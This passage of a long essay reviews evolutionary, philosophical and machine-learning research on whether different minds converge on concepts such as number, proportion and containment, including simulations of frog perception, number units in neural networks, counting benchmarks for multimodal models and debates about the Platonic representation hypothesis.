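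A third participant replied that research on natural abstractions avoids this problem by using information instead of distance. If we can convert one description into another and back without losing anything, both contain the same information, however much the distances change. This resolves the objection about distance but doesn't explain which parts of that information a mind will turn into concepts.

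### Useful perception and accurate perception

Evolution might favour concepts that are useful without being true. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that it usually does, and that even space, time and the shapes of objects are the wrong terms for describing reality. He compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files may appear inside the same folder although the computer stores them far apart on the disk. If our perception of a sheep in a pen is like this, the world may contain nothing that corresponds to "inside". A shorter article, also called *The Interface Theory of Perception*, reports that in computer simulations accurate perceptions were "never more fit" than equally complex ones tuned to survival.

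*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the argument with a frog whose eggs die if the water is too salty or too fresh. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, from freshest to saltiest, worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 points to the frog, and it can see only two colours. If it sees levels 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red, green pools are worth 17.6 points on average and red ones 4. If it sees levels 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green, red pools average 9.2 points and green ones 11, so the colours hardly help it choose. The frog does better with the first colouring, even though very fresh and very salty pools then look the same to it.

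But frogs also have to eat, and Berke and colleagues suppose that the best fly larvae live in fresh water. For illustration, the first six levels are worth 19, 20, 19, 15, 10 and 2 points for feeding, and the other five are worth nothing. A third, hypothetical need has the same points in reverse order. The table shows a frog's average score if all eleven pools are available and it picks one at random from those of the better colour.

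| How the frog divides the pools | Laying eggs | Feeding | Third need | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 4–8 and the rest | 17.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 12.3 |
| Levels 1–5 and 6–11 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

The second frog now does better overall. Its two colours distinguish fresher pools from saltier ones instead of good pools from bad ones, so it can use the same colours for different purposes.

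This result depends on the pools looking the same whatever the frog wants. If hunger changed how the frog saw them, it could use a different set of useful fictions for each need. Berke and colleagues argue that perception is not so flexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about how far goals can affect perception, so their conclusion is conditional.

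They tested the idea with simulated populations of 1,000 agents, each of which saw eleven levels of a resource in two colours. The agents started with random colour schemes and made 100 choices in each generation. Agents that earned more points tended to have more offspring, which inherited their colour scheme with occasional mutations. The researchers called a scheme accurate if it had a single boundary between lower and higher levels, which is true of only about 1% of possible schemes.

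After 1,500 generations with one task, the most common scheme was accurate in 8% of the simulations. This rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Two tasks were enough to favor accurate schemes if their rewards differed sharply. When the rewards overlapped by only about a tenth, the most common scheme was accurate in every simulation, and when they overlapped by half, it was accurate in 91%.

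Barton Anderson made a related objection to Hoffman in 2015, which Dalla Riva describes in *Between Interface and Truth*. An animal often has to correct its condition as well as judge it, so it needs to know whether it is above or below the ideal. If it sees only that its salt level is bad, it can't tell whether to look for more salt or less.

These arguments are enough to reject the claim that evolution always favours useful fictions over accurate perception. They don't show that Hoffman is wrong about space, because the simulations assume that the eleven levels are in order and that neighbouring levels have similar effects, so they can't show whether the real world has such an order. None of the agents discovers counting, though the successful ones can tell less from more, much as *E. coli* does with sugar. Hoffman's own evidence relies on generations and numbers of offspring, so he would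 weaken it if he treated time and number as mere icons. He could reply that he is only following evolutionary theory to its conclusion.

### Which differences a mind has to notice

Dalla Riva offers a mathematical account of when each side is right. Suppose a mind perceives the world in one fixed way but uses its perceptions for many tasks. For any two situations *a* and *b*, we can measure how much the difference between them matters with

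*D*(*a*, *b*) = average over all tasks of (*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*))²

where *f*(*a*) is the value of situation *a* for a particular task. If *D* is zero, the mind loses nothing by treating the two situations as the same. If *D* is greater than zero, treating them as the same leads to errors. Dalla Riva proves that the best way of perceiving keeps apart all the situations that some task distinguishes, provided the mind has room for that many perceptions. It is free to merge the rest. So Hoffman is right about differences that never matter, and Berke and colleagues are right about those that do.

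A wolf that cares only whether any sheep are out has to distinguish none from one, but not five from six. In the evening, the shepherd only has to check whether all 37 sheep are there, so he doesn't need to distinguish 35 from 36. If he also sells sheep for one coin each, every total is worth a different amount, so he has reason to distinguish them all. This would explain why speakers of Pano languages acquired more number words as economic pressure grew, while the Pirahã, who don't use money, managed without them.

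Selection may not maintain a distinction that matters only slightly. In Dalla Riva's simulations with eleven situations and eleven possible perceptions, about 65% of the population came to distinguish every situation when the tasks made all the differences important. When some of the differences hardly mattered, almost none did, because mutations blurred the distinctions faster than selection could restore them. A creature for which 36 and 37 sheep are nearly always equally good would therefore be unlikely to evolve a concept of exact number.

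*Abstractions are not Natural* expressed hope for a theorem showing that any successful agent must use certain abstractions. Dalla Riva's result is close to such a theorem, but it concerns only which situations a mind tells apart. Like the natural latent theorems, it doesn't guarantee that the mind can do any arithmetic.

### Counting lions

The philosopher Richard Joyce argued in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that we can't explain how evolution led us to believe simple arithmetic without assuming that the arithmetic is true. Suppose three lions are chasing you and two give up. If you conclude that it is now safe to slow down, the third will probably eat you. In Joyce's view, correct arithmetic helps people survive only because 1 + 1 really is 2.

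Justin Clarke-Doane, also a philosopher, replied in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that logic and facts about lions are enough to explain the danger. If there is one lion behind one bush and a different lion behind another, someone who sees only one leave is still in danger. We can describe the situation without numbers: there is a lion *x* and a lion *y*, *x* is not *y*, and every lion here is either *x* or *y*. This description is true when there are exactly two lions, and it would be just as true, and the lions just as dangerous, if the number two did not exist.

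This seems right, and it makes survival weak evidence that numbers exist as objects in their own right. It does less to weaken the idea that the world forces the concept of two on minds that need it. Anyone who consistently sorted situations by Clarke-Doane's description would treat pairs of lions differently from single lions and trios, which is a large part of having the concept.

The description also becomes very long for larger collections. To say that there are exactly 37 sheep in this way, we would have to name 37 sheep and state that the two sheep in each of the 666 possible pairs are different. A creature could avoid this by matching sheep with pebbles or by counting. So survival may not require numbers, but the need to save effort gives a creature a reason to use them, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* would predict.

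### From shared concepts to shared values

Joyce wanted to contrast arithmetic with morality. He thought that believing in moral obligations could have helped our ancestors cooperate even if no such obligations exist, so the evolution of these beliefs gives us no reason to think they are true. Clarke-Doane's reply weakens the contrast, because we can also explain how belief in arithmetic evolved without assuming that numbers exist. Still, any creature that miscounts the lions is in danger, whatever kind of society it lives in, whereas the benefits of a moral belief depend heavily on how a creature lives with others.

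One comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Different human cultures might therefore converge on an idea like "good", while intelligent aliens with an ant-like social life might not. Another commenter objected that this confuses instincts with concepts, since humans are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless but understand both ideas.

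The essay discusses values because of concerns about artificial intelligence. Some people believe that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 acquired a general concept of goodness in training. If goodness is a natural abstraction, other capable systems might find it too, and it would be safer to give them important decisions. If it is only a concept that similar learners happen to converge on, a system's idea of goodness could match ours in ordinary cases and differ badly in unusual ones. The essay compares this to image-recognition programs that normally agree with people about what is in a picture, but confidently label it a toaster when someone adds a pattern of noise that people barely notice. The essay doesn't settle which possibility is true of goodness.

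Agreement between minds about number would be poor evidence that they would also agree about goodness. A comment under *Abstractions are not Natural* quotes Yudkowsky's view that an AI might well have a concept of electrons, because they are part of the world it has to predict, but no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in its environment. The number of sheep in a field, like electrons, is part of the world. Goodness may be more like easiness, since it seems to depend at least partly on the mind that judges.

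A mind that studied humans closely would have reason to learn what they call good, because this would help it predict their behaviour. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that "good" could be a natural abstraction in this limited sense, but doubts that different kinds of agents would generally converge on it. A mind can also understand a goal without sharing it. The two players on the board could both understand "top half" and "rim", agree about the colour of every square and know what the other wanted, yet still want opposite colours on 18 of the 36 squares.

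## What artificial neural networks learn about number and space

Researchers can choose what an artificial neural network is exposed to and look inside it afterwards. This lets them run experiments similar to ones that are impossible with animals, such as raising a jellyfish in an empty ocean to see whether it learns to count. Networks did not evolve, and they share no ancestor with crows or bees. If they learn to represent number, that is a kind of evidence for convergence that other vertebrates can't provide.

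But most networks are not very independent of us. People take photographs of things that interest them, usually with whole objects in the frame, and write captions such as "three dogs". A network that learns from this material may be copying human concepts. One common type of vision network was also designed to imitate cells in the visual cortex. The most informative experiments therefore use networks that have learned very little or nothing from people.

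### Number without training

In 2019, Nasr and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, then showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Some of its units (simple elements that work roughly like neurons) responded most strongly to one number and less to nearby numbers, as number neurons in monkeys do. The researchers classed a unit as a number unit if its response varied with the number of dots but not detectably with their size, density or shape. Number units made up 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the layer they examined.

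Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. With 960 images instead of the original 336, only about 2% of the units qualified, and with 3,840 none did. With a small set of images, 12.8% of the units qualified even in an untrained network with random connection strengths. They concluded that the network's number sense came from bad statistics.

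The disappearance of the number units does not rule out units that respond strongly to number. With enough images, a statistical test can detect even a tiny effect of dot size, so a unit that responded strongly to number and very slightly to size would count as a number unit when tested with few images but not with many.

The result for untrained networks has held up better. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), Cho, Lee and colleagues found that number units made up 7.7% of the total in an untrained network and 5.7% in the same network after training on photographs. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the network's activity which of two patterns had more dots. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one.

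An untrained network of this type still applies the same small filters to every part of a picture, so each extra dot tends to produce more activity. That probably explains much of the result, and it suggests that any system that adds up responses across a scene can easily estimate number roughly. But the untrained network only contained information about number, and the classifier learned to use it from labelled examples.

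Networks also have units for zero. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) describes units in an object-recognition network that responded most to an empty picture and less as the number of items rose. Removing these units made the network worse at judging zero in particular. The units may have been responding only to the picture being blank, but the shepherd likewise only has to notice that the bucket is empty.

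### Number and proportion

Training may improve a network's ability to judge proportion, even if it hardly improves its ability to tell more from fewer. Cho and colleagues made 18,000 images of white and black dots, varying the total number from 1 to 30 and the proportion of white dots from none to all. Two white dots out of three is a higher proportion than ten out of twenty, although it is fewer white dots. When count and proportion conflict like this, younger children do no better than chance. The untrained network also performed at chance, picking the higher proportion 49.9% of the time. After training on photographs, it did so 60.6% of the time.

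The researchers explain the improvement geometrically. We can treat a network's activity as a position in a space with one dimension for each unit. Changing the number of dots moves the position in certain directions, and changing the proportion moves it in others. If these directions nearly coincide, it is hard to tell from the activity which quantity has changed. If they are at right angles, like north and east on a map, either quantity can change without affecting the reading of the other.

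Cho and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of 12 network designs. In all 12, training widened the angle between the representations of number and proportion, and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of the two. When the researchers directly altered activity in trained networks, widening the angle made it easier to read one quantity without relying on the other, and increasing the overlap made the readings less accurate.

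Networks trained on unlabeled photographs also separated the two quantities, as did networks trained only on computer-generated images, so the separation doesn't depend on what people choose to photograph. The result is also relevant to fullness, because the proportion of white dots is a part divided by a whole. But 60.6% is a poor score, and none of these networks had to judge how full a container was.

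### Redrawing squares

In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) made 50,000 pictures of 1 to 50 black squares and trained networks on them without labels. Each network had to compress a picture into an internal code and redraw it from the code. Rate-distortion theory describes the trade-off between how much information the code carries and how accurate the copy is.

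The researchers limited the codes to between 50 and 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimate that 511 nats are enough to record the position and size of every square in a picture of 50. They then fitted a simple formula to estimate the number of squares from the code. With the largest code, the average error was 1.71 squares and the Weber fraction was 0.11, slightly better than is usual for human adults.

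Estimates became less accurate as the codes became smaller, and the networks underestimated large collections. Even the smallest code had ample room for the exact number, since recording any number from 1 to 50 takes only about 4 nats. A network with little memory could therefore have kept the number and dropped the details. But the networks' task was to redraw the squares, and knowing that there are 37 doesn't help much with where to put them. The networks encoded number without being trained to, but their task affected how precisely they did so. The pictures also contained only separate squares, so the researchers had already chosen the unit to count.

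### A robot arm that counts

Exact counting requires a procedure as well as good vision. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) had a robot arm with a camera on its wrist visit up to ten balls in turn. One kind of network received the camera's pictures and the arm's movements, while another received only the pictures. Both learned from examples labelled with the correct count. The table shows their accuracy after training on a tenth of the data.

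| Earlier training of the network's visual part | Pictures and movements | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 96.8% | 60.6% |
| None | 90.1% | 75.4% |

The networks with movements mastered the number one, then two, then three, as children do. The others developed a rough ability across the whole range of numbers at once, more like an approximate number sense.

But when the researchers shuffled the movements so that they no longer matched the pictures, accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.8% to 96.6%. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that movement structures the learning rather than supplying information. The advantage may instead come from working step by step, with or without an arm. The networks with movements processed each visit in order and had a memory for earlier steps, whereas the picture-only networks received either a single picture or an average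 of several, which loses their order. In either case, the arm's routine already provided one step for each ball.

### Numbers on a helix

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its training text contains many numerals and sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three such models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 in their internal activity as a helix, a number line wound like a spring. On a helix that turns once every ten numbers, 3, 13 and 23 lie directly above one another. The models' helix combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

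Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles. On the circle of ten, 37 is seven tenths of the way round and 8 is eight tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 45. The other parts of the helix help determine the rest of the answer. In this account, ordinary addition relies partly on the modular arithmetic that Minsky thought useless for keeping track of real things.

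Unsurprisingly, a language model puts 38 after 37, since people have written the numbers in that order countless times. The circles also look like a product of human notation, because 2, 5, 10 and 100 all suit a base-ten system. A model trained on Mesopotamian tablets, which grouped numbers by sixties, might well use different circles. The method of adding is more surprising, since the people who wrote the sums did not work them out by combining angles. The models apparently developed their own method of reproducing people's answers during training.

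### Counting what is in a picture

Some models take both pictures and text, so we can ask them how many sheep a photograph shows. Their training prepares them poorly for this because, according to *CountVideoBench* (2026), their visual parts usually learn by matching pictures with captions, which provide almost no guidance about number. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, links other counting errors to the way models divide a picture into patches. It also reports that models often match or beat specialised counting programs if they locate each object before counting.

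Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models using the principles of counting that Gelman and Gallistel identified in people. Grok 4.20 gave the right number of dots at least 80% of the time only for up to 3 dots, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for up to about 150. An observer who estimated with a Weber fraction of 0.11 would get 150 exactly right only about 2% of the time, so the Gemini models must have been doing something more exact than estimating. Photographs were harder, with a best score of 92% for pictures of 2 to 10 objects and 52% for pictures of 8 to 80.

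The researchers also let the models place numbered tags on a picture, as a child points while counting. The tags rarely improved accuracy, but they showed how the models went wrong. In crowded scenes, the models' mistakes were mostly skipped objects. Reversing the order of counting often changed the answer, even though a correct count doesn't depend on which item comes first. Compared with counting twice in the same order, reversing the order raised the rate of conflicting answers by 51.5 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.7 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so some models have come much closer than others to a proper counting routine.

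Deciding what to count is a separate difficulty. For *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 546 photographs of scenes with mirrors and glass. One shows cats in five places. Two of these are reflections, and one reflection shows a cat that is also directly visible, so there are four cats. The correct answer is five if the question is about appearances, four if it is about cats, two if it is about reflections, and one if it is about cats visible both directly and in reflection.

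Forty models answered a set of several such questions about each scene. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, but it answered every question correctly for only 13% of the sets, compared with 96% for people. GPT-6 Astra managed 3%. Models were generally better at counting appearances than at working out which appearances belonged to the same thing. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered 24% of the sets perfectly when it received all the questions about a scene together, up from 7%. Seeing the other questions may have made it clearer which unit to count for each one, much as an explanation helped some children to count a broken fork as one.

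These photographs also test a simple spatial judgment, because an object seen through a window is on the far side of the glass, while one reflected in it is on the viewer's side. When asked how many objects were visible in a particular way, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by about 31% of the correct answer on average, and people by 1%. A model has to make this distinction to identify what a glass case contains, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether models can tell that one object is inside another, so a model that failed their test might still recognise an apple in a bowl.

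### Whether networks are becoming alike

Other research compares networks without looking specifically for number, size or containment. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's view that we perceive only a shadow of a more fundamental reality.

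Researchers can compare what a vision network and a language model learn by giving pictures to the first and the matching captions to the second. The two networks have different units, so researchers compare which items each network treats as similar. One measure, centered kernel alignment, uses a table for each network of how similar every pair of items is, and scores how well the tables match from 0 to 1. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, lists the ten items closest to each item in each network and calculates how much the lists overlap.

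*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can get high similarity scores without being alike. If a network has many units compared with the number of items, the first measure gives a positive score even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so some are likely to score high by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly paired pictures with the wrong captions and counted only similarity above the level these mismatched pairs produced.

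After the correction, the first measure no longer rose systematically as models became larger. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Better networks are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements converge.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues disputed part of this conclusion in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They point out that the two measures in the earlier comparison differ in two ways. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. For each network, they therefore used 1,023 links to join all 1,024 items into a single web with the shortest possible total length, then counted how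 many links two networks had in common. Agreement on links, like agreement on neighbours, was significant for all 204 pairs of networks and generally rose with size.

When You et al. also required the linked items to be similar distances apart, agreement fell and its rise with size flattened out. At one strict setting, where a 1% difference in distance reduced a link's weight to 37%, about 6% of the original agreement remained. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, even across a whole collection, but much less on the distances between them.

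The new measure is less global than it sounds, because the shortest web always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may be partly why the two measures agreed so closely. But the earlier example of the two greys would lead us to expect the weak agreement on distances.

### More alike before training

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used 800 problems to compare 14 trained language models with one another, and did the same for untrained models. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, both on the table-matching measure (0.864 against 0.612) and in the overlap of nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). Chance alone would give an overlap of less than 0.01. Untrained models contain no information about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design and from receiving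 the same text.

The score of 0.612 is hard to interpret, because trained models score between 0.83 and 0.90 in several of the paper's other comparisons. Late layers, where trained models are much less alike (0.274), may have lowered the average. Even so, a high score for two language models is weak evidence that both have discovered the structure of reality. The finding is less of a problem for comparisons between pictures and captions, because little in an untrained network would connect a caption with its picture.

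Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on the mathematical problems that most of them got right (0.89, compared with 0.76 on the hard ones). The opposite was true of questions about science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models end up with similar ones. Minsky would have expected this, but the models could also have copied the same methods from human text.

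Comparing networks with different vision systems tests how much the senses matter. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze. Most networks whose vision systems used a recent design, the transformer, became more alike as they learned. One with an older design, ResNet, did not. It still reached its goal in the maze 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the networks that resembled one another (72% to 74%). In another environment, with a wall, it succeeded only 30% of the time, while the others succeeded 56% to 92% of the time.

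To find its way through a maze, a network has to take some account of barriers, the basis of enclosure. The maze result suggests that two networks can handle the same barriers about equally well while organising their perceptions differently. Li and colleagues did not investigate whether any of the networks distinguished inside from outside.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between networks can't show what either one represents. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the same mental state occurs when someone sees a dog and when they see a horse in bad light, its causes don't settle whether it means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Similarly, a unit that responds to eight dots might represent the number eight, or only a certain length of edge.

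Landau and Keren recommend checking what the rest of the system uses the state for. Two of the counting experiments did something like this. In one, removing the zero units damaged a network's judgment of zero. In the other, Jia and colleagues secretly added or removed a tag, and the models that pointed accurately based their answers on the altered tags. The number units in an untrained network would fail such a test, because nothing in the network uses them.
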